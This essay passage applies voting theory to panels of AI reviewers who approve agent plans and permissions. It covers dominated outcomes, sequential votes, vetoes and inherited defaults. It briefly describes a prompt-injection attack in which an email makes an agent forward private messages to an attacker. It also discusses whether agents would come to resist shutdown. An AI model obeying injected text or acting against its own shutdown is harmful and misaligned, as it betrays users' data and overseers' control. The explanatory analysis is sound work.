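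With four options, all four systems can fail. In Babichenko and colleagues' example for approval voting with a fixed tie-break, all five voters prefer option P to option Q. The first two voters like P best but approve Q and R. Unless the third and fourth voters also approve Q, R will win, and R is their last choice. So they approve Q, and it wins. If the first two had approved P and R, the other three would have elected S, the first two's last choice. With random tie-breaking, the dominated option does not win outright in the paper's examples, but it can be among the tied winners.

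The outcome can get worse with more options. Babichenko and colleagues report that Conitzer and Xia constructed cases, with any number of options, in which all but one of the losing options dominate the winner.

### What the reviewers need to know

All these results assume that the voters know each other's rankings, and one wrong belief about a single pair of options can undo the benefits of foresight. In the earlier pairwise agenda A, B, C, D, forward-looking reviewers choose B. But suppose reviewer 1 wrongly thinks that reviewer 3 would rather postpone the migration than do it without a backup. Reviewer 1 then expects C to win the final vote, supports it over B, and helps to bring about D.

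Reviewers also need to predict how the others will reason. If reviewer 3 knows that reviewer 1 votes at face value, reviewer 3 can see that B will lose to C in the second vote and that D will then win. Reviewer 3 therefore supports A in the first vote, and A goes through. But if reviewer 3 assumes that reviewer 1 is looking ahead, reviewer 3 votes for B, reviewer 1 switches to C, and the panel ends up with D, even though two of the three reviewers looked ahead.

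*Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* shows that when committee members do not know each other's preferences, a Condorcet winner can lose even if they handle this uncertainty rationally and nearly all of them like it best.

Published instructions would make some AI reviewers easier to predict than human committee members. But to look ahead, reviewers also need to know the agenda. Miller describes what Duncan Black called ordinary committee procedure, in which members propose new amendments as the discussion goes on. An agent that devises a new plan after each refusal does much the same. Reviewers then can't use backward induction, which starts from the last proposal, because nobody has thought of that proposal yet.

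### Do language models vote strategically?

Direct evidence on this is scarce. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model knows its own ranking and the other four ballots, and in half the elections it could get a better result by misreporting its preferences. They found no peer-reviewed measurements of language models' performance on this task, and they published only baselines. A random valid ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model would have to beat that rate to show any skill. The test also has no stages, so a good score would not show that a model can work backwards through an agenda.

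A bargaining experiment comes closer. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of the language model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One copy proposed a single plan, and all three voted on it. Unless the vote was unanimous, every group received a fallback payoff. Two of the four available plans were better than the fallback for every group. A third gave the proposer's group the most but was worse than the fallback for one group, whose representative always asked for one of the two plans that benefited everyone.

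The voters behaved as the theory predicts for a last vote. Over 120 votes, they passed all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the threatened group's representative vetoed all 83 that would have hurt that group. The proposer had to reason only one step further back. It knew the payoffs, the other group's request and the need for three yes votes, yet it offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. A random choice would have done so about half the time. In the other 54 games, it offered the plan that gave its own group the highest payoff, lost the vote, and left everyone with a fallback that two available plans dominated.

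Showing the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit raised the number of mutually beneficial offers from 6 to 31. A related test with GPT-4.1 gave the proposer the same kind of count and told it to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. It then chose its best plan with enough supporters more often, by 32 percentage points. These models could use a forecast of the vote when given most of it, but often didn't make one themselves. Ali's games had a single final vote, so they test looking one step ahead, but the migration agendas require looking two steps ahead.

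Other experiments suggest that longer procedures would be harder. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested models on games with formally specified rules. Three of the models did well in most settings, but performance fell as the number of game steps increased.

Models can also try to act strategically and get it wrong. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that pair participants with partners according to the preferences they report. Under two procedures, the models mostly reported their preferences truthfully. Under another, EADA, some gained by misreporting, but misreporting often left a model with a worse match, even when a different misreport would have improved its match. Reviewers like these would fit neither column of the table above, because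 they neither vote at face value nor calculate correctly.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found wide differences between them. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a player who cares only about its own score should defect. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

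Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Backward induction predicts this behavior, but Affonso thinks GPT-5 Nano was treating each round as a separate game. Cooperation in the last round doesn't prove a lack of foresight either, since a model may value fairness for its own sake.

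The variation matters more than the reason for it to a reviewer trying to predict the rest of a panel. Cooperation rates fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. If voting habits shift as much, replacing one reviewer with a newer version could change the outcome of an agenda even if every reviewer's instructions stay the same.

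## Approving a plan part by part

In the agendas discussed so far, reviewers vote on whole plans. Often they vote on the parts instead, such as whether an agent may read customer records and whether it may send email. This keeps the questions short because ten yes-or-no votes replace a choice among 1,024 plans. But together the votes determine a plan that perhaps no reviewer has considered as a whole.

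A reviewer has separable preferences if their choice about each part stays the same however the other parts are decided. Someone who would let an agent delete old files only if it first makes a backup does not have separable preferences, because their choice about the deletion depends on the backup.

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of a voter who wants both longer prison sentences and new prisons. Because the jails are already crowded, the voter would rather have neither than longer sentences alone. A ranking of outcomes is separable if the voter's preference on each question does not depend on the results of the others. With two yes-or-no questions, 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings are separable. With three, only 384 of 40,320 are, or less than 1%.

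### Three permissions

Suppose an agent that manages a shared inbox asks for permission to read untrusted text such as incoming email, to read private data, and to take external actions such as sending messages. Each of three reviewers most wants to grant a different pair of these permissions.

| | Untrusted text | Private data | External action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | no |
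| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

All three reviewers rank granting everything last. If they vote on the permissions separately and at the same time, each permission passes by two votes to one, and the agent gets all three. Each of the other seven options dominates this outcome.

The reviewers have good reason to fear an agent with all three permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 31, 2025) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent then treats as instructions. For example, a spam email could tell an agent with all three permissions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the permissions stops that attack. Meta therefore recommends that an agent have at most two of the three in a session until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks.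 If an agent needs all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

Each reviewer's ballot obeys this rule, but the combined result breaks it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves which rules avoid this problem when an odd number of people vote by majority on each question. A rule against granting two particular permissions together avoids it. If one majority granted the first and another granted the second, at least one person would be in both majorities, and that person's ballot would break the rule. Three majorities need not have anyone in common, so a rule against granting three permissions together can be broken even when every ballot obeys it. In general, a rule avoids the problem only if it can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two questions.

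A system could enforce the Rule of Two on the combined result, but it would then need a way to choose which permission to withhold. It couldn't use the votes to choose, since each permission has the same support.

The reviewers could also try to avoid the problem by anticipating each other's votes. If reviewer 1 expects the others to vote for their favourite pairs, voting against untrusted text would leave the agent with only the other two permissions. But if all three reviewers reason this way and each drops a different "yes", every permission gets one vote and the agent gets nothing. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this kind of difficulty an exposure problem, where the best vote on one question depends on the results of the others.

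### Winners that nobody voted for

The pattern in the table is well known from elections. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination of answers can get fewer votes than any other combination. In its smallest example, three voters choose a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes for two Democrats and one Republican, and each chooses the Republican for a different office. Democrats win all three offices, though nobody voted for three Democrats. With 13 voters, the winning combination can be the only one of the eight that nobody chose.

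This happened with the 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. None of the 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the combination that won. That is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers.

Brams and colleagues stress that the paradox alone doesn't show that voters would prefer another outcome, since the winning combination might be everyone's second choice. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, looked at voters' preferences over whole combinations and showed that, without separability, voters can end up with a combination that every other combination dominates. The three permissions are an example.

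### Announcing each result before the next vote

Lacy and Niou considered voting in sequence as a remedy. Here, the reviewers would vote on untrusted text, then private data, then external action, and hear each result before the next vote. This works for the permissions if all the reviewers prefer granting any two to granting one or none.

If each reviewer votes towards their favourite plan among those still possible, untrusted text passes by two votes to one. This rules out reviewer 3's favourite pair, so reviewer 3 decides between the other two pairs by voting for or against private data. All three reviewers then refuse external action if private data passed and grant it if private data failed. Either way, the agent gets two permissions that are some reviewer's favourite pair, so no other plan dominates the outcome. Reviewers who anticipate later votes also end up granting two permissions.

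The order of permissions still matters because, when reviewers support the best remaining plan, the first permission always passes. A designer who worries most about external action should therefore not put the permission for it first.

Sequential voting always rules out a plan that everyone ranks last, because the final vote is between two complete plans and everyone would vote for the other one. For the same reason, it rules out a plan that would lose head-to-head to every other plan. But the final vote compares the winner with only one other plan, so others may still dominate it.

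### How bad a sequence can be

In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied voters who decide a series of yes-or-no questions by majority. Each voter knows the order of the questions and everyone else's preferences, and learns each result before the next vote. The voters reason backwards from the last question, as the migration reviewers did.

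In one example, three residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool and then on whether to build a tennis court.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | both | court only | pool only | neither |
| Resident 2 | pool only | both | court only | neither |
| Resident 3 | court only | neither | pool only | both |

If the pool passes, residents 2 and 3 will vote against the court, leaving only the pool. If the pool fails, all three will vote for the court. The vote on the pool is therefore a choice between "pool only" and "court only". Resident 1 wants a pool whether or not there is a court, but likes "court only" better than "pool only" and so votes against the pool. Resident 3 does the same, so the residents build only the court.

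That outcome is efficient, since it is resident 3's favourite. With more questions, the outcome can be inefficient. Forward-looking voting on a series of questions gives the same result as a knockout tournament. The first round pairs plans that differ only on the last question, and each later round pairs winners that first differ one question earlier. With ten questions there are 1,024 plans, but the winner has to beat only ten of them. A plan that would have beaten the winner can be knocked out by another plan before the two meet.

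Xia and colleagues proved that, with p questions and at least 2p² + 1 voters, some sets of preferences produce a winner that almost every other plan dominates. Their theorem gives the number of dominating plans as 2ᵖ − p(p+1)/2, or 969 for ten questions and at least 201 voters. The correct number is 968, because the formula includes the winner itself. With two questions, the formula gives one dominating plan, which is impossible if there are no ties. The winner beats two of its three rivals, and one of those two has already beaten the third. If everyone preferred the third plan to the winner, it would have won that earlier contest.

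In the case with ten questions, even the most satisfied voter ranks the winner seventh from last out of 1,024 plans. The voters can't all rank it lower than that, because it wins ten majority contests. At least one voter must therefore side with it in six or more of them, and that voter must rank at least six plans below it.

### Small panels

A panel of AI reviewers is unlikely to have 201 members, but the theorem doesn't show that smaller panels are safe, because its construction may work with fewer voters than it specifies. With three questions, the theorem requires 19 voters and guarantees only one dominating plan, but the three migration reviewers can produce the same result.

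Suppose the full move with a backup is again scheduled for tonight, and the reviewers vote on three changes in this order: skip the backup, postpone the move, and move only half the database. They all rank any plan that combines changes below the four earlier plans. The votes then go as they did when the reviewers considered those plans one at a time, and the agent moves everything without a backup.

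Panels with an even number of members can do even worse if they have to break ties. For one tie-breaking method and ten questions, Xia and colleagues constructed preferences for two voters who each rank at most five plans below the winner. Together they rank at most ten plans below it, so both voters prefer at least 1,013 others to the winner.

These results use preferences chosen to produce bad outcomes, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how often a real panel would reach one.

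### Reordering the questions

The migration panel could have avoided its mistake by changing the order of the questions, since only one of the six orders leads to the dominated plan. But choosing a good order requires knowing the reviewers' preferences, and whoever chooses it gains power over the outcome. Xia and colleagues show that with three questions, the six orders can produce six different winners. With four or more questions and enough voters, the voters' preferences can be such that every plan wins under some order.

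Changing the order of the questions doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues constructed preferences for which the same plan wins under every order, although every voter ranks it near the bottom. With ten questions and at least 2,048 voters, the winner is among every voter's twelve least preferred plans. It is still Pareto-efficient, because for every other plan, at least one voter prefers the winner.

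A smaller example shows that the outcome can also be dominated whatever order the reviewers vote in. Suppose an agent proposes upgrading three similar services, and the reviewers vote on the upgrades one at a time. They care only about how many services it upgrades.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, who would like to start small | one | two | three | none |
| Reviewer 2, who wants the services to match | three | none | one | two |
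| Reviewer 3, who wants to keep one old service as a fallback | two | three | none | one |

All three reviewers would rather upgrade everything than nothing. But two of them prefer no upgrades to one, two prefer one to two, and two prefer two to three. Whatever the panel has already approved, a majority will therefore refuse the last upgrade. Knowing this, a majority refuses the second for the same reason, and then the first. The agent upgrades nothing, and the order makes no difference because only the number of upgrades matters. (These are the migration rankings again, with "three" in place of the full move with a backup and "none" in place of the move without one.)

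Changing the questions may help more. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) studied voters who each prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal point. They found that redefining the issues can make the voters better off overall. For example, a committee funding two projects could vote on the total budget and how to split it, instead of on each project's budget.

### Which preferences prevent the problem

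Xia and colleagues also asked whether the worst cases disappear when voters' preferences have more structure. For ten questions, the table shows how low the winner can be in the ranking of the voter most satisfied with it.

| Voters' preferences | Worst possible position out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Any strict ranking | 7th from last |
| Choices on earlier questions don't depend on later ones | between 7th and 10th from last |
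| Separable | between 32nd and 64th from last |
| Earlier questions always matter more | 256th from the top |

The result in the second row is the most discouraging. *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* proposed this condition as a more realistic alternative to separability. It lets a reviewer's view on sending email depend on an earlier decision about reading private data, but not the other way round. The condition helps people who vote at face value, for whom the worst case is about as bad as with separable preferences, but it does little for forward-looking voters. With ten questions and at least 221 forward-looking voters, at least 624 plans can dominate the winner.

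In the last row, everyone ranks the questions in the same order of importance and cares about a later question only when two plans have the same answers to all the earlier ones. This guarantees an efficient outcome if there are no ties. Suppose everyone preferred some other plan to the winner. Then they would all prefer that plan's answer to the first question on which the two plans differ, and that answer would have won the vote.

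Few panels would meet this condition. Reviewers chosen to guard against different dangers will probably disagree about which part of a plan matters most.

### When all preferences are separable

That kind of disagreement can cause a dominated outcome even when every reviewer has separable preferences. For example, the reviewers could cast the same ballots as in the permissions table, but now judge each permission independently of the others. Each wants two permissions granted and one refused, and cares more about the refusal than about the other two together. The majority still grants all three, although every reviewer would rather grant none.

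Voting in sequence doesn't help here, because the reviewers' choices on one permission don't depend on the results for the others. Xia and colleagues prove that when preferences are separable in this way, forward-looking voting in any order gives the same outcome as separate votes.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, use the same pattern in an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief. Their theorem goes beyond majority voting and covers any rule that fills each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat. It assumes at least two candidates for every seat, and either at least three seats or two seats with three or more candidates for one of them. It also assumes that voters may have any separable preferences and report them honestly. Under these conditions, the only rule that never elects a dominated group is a dictatorship,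 in which the same voter's favourite wins every seat.

Part of the proof applies directly to panels of specialists. Suppose one reviewer has the final say on whether an agent may read customer records, and another on whether it may email customers. The first wants to allow both but cares more about the emails. The second wants to allow neither but objects more to the reading. They therefore let the agent read the records but not send emails, though both would prefer the reverse. The same can happen if one permission needs a simple majority and the other needs unanimity. A rule that always avoids dominated outcomes must give the same groups of reviewers the power to decide every part.

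Majority voting on each part separately always gives a Pareto-efficient outcome when there are two yes-or-no questions and an odd number of voters with separable preferences. The majorities on the two questions overlap, so at least one person gets their favourite result on both. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that this is the only case where a rule that treats all voters alike and decides every question in the same way guarantees Pareto efficiency.

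They also give a test for efficiency. If the result matches at least one person's entire ballot, it is efficient for any separable preferences. If it matches nobody's entire ballot, there are separable preferences consistent with the votes under which everyone would prefer the opposite answer to every question. An approval log could therefore flag results of the second kind for another look, although only the reviewers' full preferences would show whether they were actually inefficient.

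The theorem allows reviewers to care about some parts more than others. If each reviewer gave every part equal weight, majority voting would be efficient, as Özkal-Sanver and Sanver point out, because it minimizes the total number of disagreements between the reviewers' ballots and the result. In the permissions example, each reviewer gets two of their three wishes when everything is granted and one when everything is refused. They all prefer the refusal only because each cares more about refusing one permission, different for each reviewer, than about granting the other two.

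The theorem also doesn't imply that dominated outcomes are common. Benoît and Kornhauser think they are unlikely in large elections, because with thousands or millions of different voters, almost any outcome will be somebody's favourite. A panel of three reviewers has much less protection, because with ten yes-or-no questions, at least 1,021 of the 1,024 possible plans are nobody's favourite.

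## Vetoes, defaults and missed package deals

If every reviewer can veto an agent's actions, no approved action leaves any of them worse off than the default, but they can still all end up worse off than they needed to be.

Suppose an agent works for two teams and needs approval from both team leads, X and Y. It proposes rewriting a shared module, which would save X's team ten hours of work a month but add one hour for Y's team. It also proposes a new file format, which would save Y's team ten hours a month but add one for X's team.

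| What goes ahead | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite only | +10 | −1 |
| New format only | −1 | +10 |
| Both | +9 | +9 |

Y vetoes the rewrite, X vetoes the new format, and both teams miss out on nine hours a month. X and Y have separable preferences, and there are only two questions. Under those conditions, majority voting with an odd number of reviewers would rule out a Pareto-inefficient outcome, but vetoes can still produce one.

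Foresight doesn't help. Once X has the rewrite, X would gain nothing from approving the new format and would lose an hour, so X vetoes it. Y expects this, so Y vetoes the rewrite instead of approving it in the hope that X will return the favour. To get both changes, X and Y need to approve them together, either as a single proposal or by each making their approval conditional on the other's.

The problem arises here because nobody proposes the package. Suppose a committee considers a series of complete plans, and a new plan replaces the current one only if every member prefers it. If members vote for whichever of the two plans they prefer, they never end up with a plan they all like less than one they rejected. Each replacement is better for every member, so a plan that everyone prefers to the final one would also have been better for everyone than the plan in place when it was proposed,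 and they would have accepted it. This guarantee did not apply to the migration panel, which decided by majority.

A veto committee can therefore do badly if the best plans never reach it. This happened in Ali's bargaining experiment, where the proposer rarely offered a plan that benefited everyone.

### Incomplete preferences as a committee

A similar loss comes up in a debate about whether a single agent can safely have gaps in its preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pizzas would switch for a penny, but someone with a gap might keep the one they have even if offered a penny to switch.

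In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell revisit Wentworth's 2019 model of agents with incomplete preferences. It treats the agent as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking of the options and a veto, so the committee swaps one option for another only if all members agree. Any incomplete preferences over a finite set of options fit this model as long as they contain no cycles. Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with such a committee, since nobody can lead it through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it still misses gains that its members could secure by contracting in advance.

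In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of those. No single utility function can represent this. If having no joint preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the joint preference for pepperoni.

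Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Making both swaps would benefit them both. But John vetoes the swap to anchovy, and if he didn't, David would veto the swap to pepperoni. They are in the same position as X and Y.

### A contract with a lottery in it

In Wentworth and Lorell's main version, John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. They don't know which offers are coming. Before the offers arrive, John could promise not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

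If each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese, there are 64 possible sequences of offers. The table shows how many of them end with each topping. The last column gives averages for a contract in which John always gives up the veto and a random draw at signing decides whether David does, with a two-thirds chance that he does.

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John gives up a veto | Both give up a veto | Random draw for David |
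|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both always gave up their vetoes, they would get anchovy less often than with no contract, which is bad for David. With the utilities above, he would still gain slightly overall, but he would lose if anchovy were worth more than 3.5 to him. The random draw removes this risk because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

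This is dominance between gambles, judged before the offers arrive, so one of them may still regret the contract afterwards. If the offers are mushroom, anchovy and mushroom again, the contract leaves John with anchovy, the worst option for John apart from cheese. John would then want the veto back, so the contract has to be binding.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of those two. Preferences without this pattern can be represented by a single utility function. They conclude that a committee whose members keep making such contracts will eventually act like a single agent with complete preferences.

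They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list several weak points. The members vote on each swap without thinking ahead but do think ahead when they write the contract, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets the terms for them. The members also need to agree on how likely the offers are, though if they disagree, they may be able to bet on the difference. The value of holding a pizza can change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract may have to set a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The members may also fail to agree on how to share the gains.

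### Can an agent keep its gaps?

The argument matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but don't resist being shut down. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so it would not spend resources to bring about either. If agents tend to complete their preferences, it might come to prefer one over the other.

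Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid dominated outcomes without filling the gaps in its preferences. It can, for example, refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up pepperoni for anchovy would then refuse to swap the anchovy for mushroom, even though it has no preference between anchovy and mushroom.

An agent can also plan. If it has mushroom and sees that two swaps lead to pepperoni, it can make both because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, without needing an opinion about anchovy. Petersen proved that an agent following a suitable planning rule never passes up a course of action that would predictably be better by its own standards, however complex its series of choices.

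Wentworth responded that safety depends on what the agent's choices reveal, and that an agent might have gaps in theory but still act as if it had none. Petersen thinks the gaps can show up in behaviour too. If an agent can compare options only within the same category, it can discard all but the best in each category and still choose arbitrarily between categories. But when they discussed this, Petersen had not yet worked out how the planning rule would affect an agent that also met Thornley's other conditions.

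Petersen's reply is convincing for a single agent that can carry out its own plan. Such an agent could adopt the pizza lottery as a policy, which would remove the loss without giving the agent a general preference between anchovy and mushroom. But the reply doesn't help X and Y, because they are separate people and the one who has already benefited has no reason to complete the plan. They need a joint decision or a binding promise. However, some vetoes, such as those that enforce hard limits on an agent, should not be traded away.

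### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Promises are especially important when a decision stays in force until everyone agrees to change it. Suppose an agent has narrow access to a company's servers and can get broad access only if the heads of operations and security both agree. Going back to narrow access would also require both to agree. The table shows what broad access is worth to each, compared with narrow access.

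| | Operations | Security |
|---|---|---|
| This week, during an outage | +3 | +1 |
| Each ordinary week | +1 | −2 |

The heads of security and operations would both rather give the agent broad access for this week only than keep its access narrow throughout. But the head of security knows that operations will veto the return to narrow access next week, and so refuses broad access now, which leaves the agent with narrow access in both weeks.

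The same thing can happen in reverse. If the agent already had broad access and a security scare made both heads want to restrict it for a week, operations might refuse for fear of never getting the access back.

In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analyse this kind of bargaining, with public spending as their motivating example. In a recession, every party may want to spend more, but fiscal conservatives may refuse because they expect their opponents to block cuts once the economy recovers.

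A 2011 draft of the paper sets out a model with two players and two policies, L and R. In each period, circumstances change and the players vote. The policy changes only if both agree, and the resulting policy becomes the default for the next period. A player's current preference is a number θ. The player gets θ from R and −θ from L, so a positive θ means R is better for that player now.

Let V(L) and V(R) be the value to the player of starting the next period with each default, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the player gives to the next period. The player votes for R if

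θ + δV(R) > −θ + δV(L), or equivalently θ > δ(V(L) − V(R))/2.

A player who ignored the future would vote for R whenever θ was above zero. A player who would rather have L as the next default votes for R only above a higher threshold. If L is in place and θ is between zero and that threshold, this player blocks R despite wanting it now. When the other player also wants R now, keeping L is dominated, because both would gain from having R for this period with everything afterwards unchanged.

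The default matters only when the players disagree, so each player defends the default that suits them in those cases. Even if the head of security wanted broad access in most weeks, that would be no reason to want it as the default, because operations would want it in those weeks too and the two could agree to it. The head of security would choose a default based on the other weeks.

Disagreement also reinforces itself. Suppose the two heads have an even chance of disagreeing each week. A default set today will last, on average, one further week before they next agree. If the chance of disagreement rises to 90%, the average rises to nine weeks. A longer-lasting default is more valuable, so both heads have more reason to block changes, which makes disagreement more likely still. Dziuda and Loeper show that the model can therefore have several equilibria. They also show that when these equilibria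 can be ranked by how strongly the players defend their defaults, both players do best in the one where they defend them least.

More patient players block more changes because they care more about future defaults. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper find that sufficiently patient players may never agree, even if their preferences are almost the same.

The problem also depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority rule in this model, one player's vote is always decisive. That player can reverse a decision later, so they have no reason to defend a default. Requiring more players to agree brings the problem back and makes it worse.

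A rule that lets either head restrict the agent's access but requires both to expand it can backfire. Operations would have more reason to resist restrictions, because they would be hard to undo. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, a rule that favours one policy can reduce how often that policy is in force.

One proposal is to fix the default in advance, for example by having new laws expire on a set date. In the model, players facing a fixed default vote according to their current preferences. If broad access lapsed automatically after a week, the head of security could approve it during the outage without worrying that it would continue into the next week.

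But the best default may depend on circumstances. Dziuda and Loeper show that if the designer can choose the right default for each situation, total welfare is at least as high with a fixed default as with an inherited one. A single fixed default for all situations can do worse than an inherited one when circumstances change slowly and the players rarely disagree, although the difference was small in their examples. A fixed default doesn't produce package deals either. If operations badly needed broad access one week and security badly needed a restriction the next, each might still veto the other's request over a minor drawback.

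### The House of Lords votes of 2003

A well-known case from the UK shows why a default may not be Pareto-dominated even when a group rejects every proposal to replace it and hardly anyone defends it.

On 4 February 2003, the House of Commons voted on seven options for the membership of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament. MPs voted yes or no on each and could support as many as they liked. They rejected all seven, three of them without a formal count. The votes on the other four were close enough to show how divided they were:

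| Option, in voting order | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appointed | 245 | 323 |
| Fully elected | 272 | 289 |
| 80% elected | 281 | 284 |
| 60% elected | 253 | 316 |

These figures come from *House of Lords Reform 1997–2010*, a House of Lords Library chronology (Clarke and Purvis, 2010). Two of the counts match those in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords Reform — Option 1 (Fully Appointed)* (2003) and *House of Lords Reform — Option 4 (80 per Cent. Elected)* (2003).

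The default was the existing House of Lords, which still had 92 hereditary members. Six days before the vote, the prime minister, Tony Blair, had told MPs that everyone agreed the Lords should not stay as it was. Most MPs probably wanted a change. About 500 of the roughly 565 who took part voted for either a fully appointed or a fully elected chamber, unless many voted for both.

But they did not agree on a replacement. If MPs voted sincerely, then for each of the four options in the table, at least 284 of them preferred the existing chamber, so none of the options dominated it. The 80% option could have dominated the existing chamber only if all 284 of its opponents voted against it despite preferring it to the existing chamber.

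In BBC News' *The maths of Lords reform* (2003), the game theorist Andrew Lilico suggested that some MPs liked the 60% option best and the 80% option second. They might have voted against the 80% option, which came up first, because they expected the 60% option to pass later. The 60% option then lost by 63 votes. If two such MPs had voted for the 80% option instead of against it, it would have passed by 283 to 282.

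*Conservative Members And Lords Reform* (Tyler 2003), a motion submitted by a Liberal Democrat MP two days after the vote, named the constituencies of four Conservatives who had backed the fully elected and 60% options but not the 80% one. If their preferences were single-peaked, they liked 80% better than at least one of the two options they supported, and so better than the default. Their votes would then have been tactical or mistaken. But the votes alone can't rule out that they had some other reason to dislike the 80% option.

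Lilico thought that 80% was probably the only mostly elected option that a majority preferred to no change. If so, the Commons kept a default that would have lost a straight vote against an available alternative. That would be a failure of majority rule. Pareto dominance is a much stronger claim, and a single MP who sincerely preferred the existing chamber would refute it.

To avoid a repeat of 2003, when no option won, the UK Government's policy paper *The House of Lords* (2007) proposed an alternative vote ballot in which MPs would rank the options. MPs objected, and the government went back to the separate yes-or-no votes used in 2003. According to Clarke and Purvis, the Commons then approved an 80% elected chamber by 305 to 267 and a fully elected one by 337 to 224. Both incompatible options could pass because MPs voted on each separately and never had to choose between them.

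## Participants with different beliefs

John and David could design their pizza lottery because they agreed on how likely each offer was. Approvers often disagree about what will happen. An option can then be dominated in expectation, meaning that every approver expects the same alternative to be at least as good for them and at least one expects it to be better, even though one of them is sure to prefer the original option once the outcome is known.

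Suppose an agent divides a day of computing time between two research teams, led by Gita and Hugo. Each lead values the whole day at 1 and half of it at 0.5. Before dividing the time, the agent will learn whether that morning's weather forecast was right. Gita is 90% sure that it will be right and Hugo is 90% sure that it will be wrong, though neither team's work depends on the weather.

| Plan | Gita expects | Hugo expects | If the forecast is right | If it is wrong |
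|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the day equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Give the day to whoever was right | 0.9 | 0.9 | Gita 1, Hugo 0 | Gita 0, Hugo 1 |

Each lead expects to do better with the bet than with an equal split, so the bet Pareto-dominates the split by their own expectations. Judged by results, neither plan dominates the other, because the loser would have done better with half the day.

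Economists call these two standards ex ante and ex post efficiency. A plan is ex ante efficient if no other plan gives everyone a higher expected utility, based on their own beliefs. It is ex post efficient if, whatever happens, no other result would have been better for everyone. The equal split is only ex post efficient. Ex ante efficiency is stricter because if a plan led to a dominated result in a situation that everyone thought possible, replacing that result would raise everyone's expected utility, so the plan would not be ex ante efficient either.

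### Shared beliefs and fixed weights

If Gita and Hugo agreed on the chance p that the forecast was right, the bet would be worth p to Gita and 1 − p to Hugo. These values add up to 1, so the bet could not give both of them more than 0.5.

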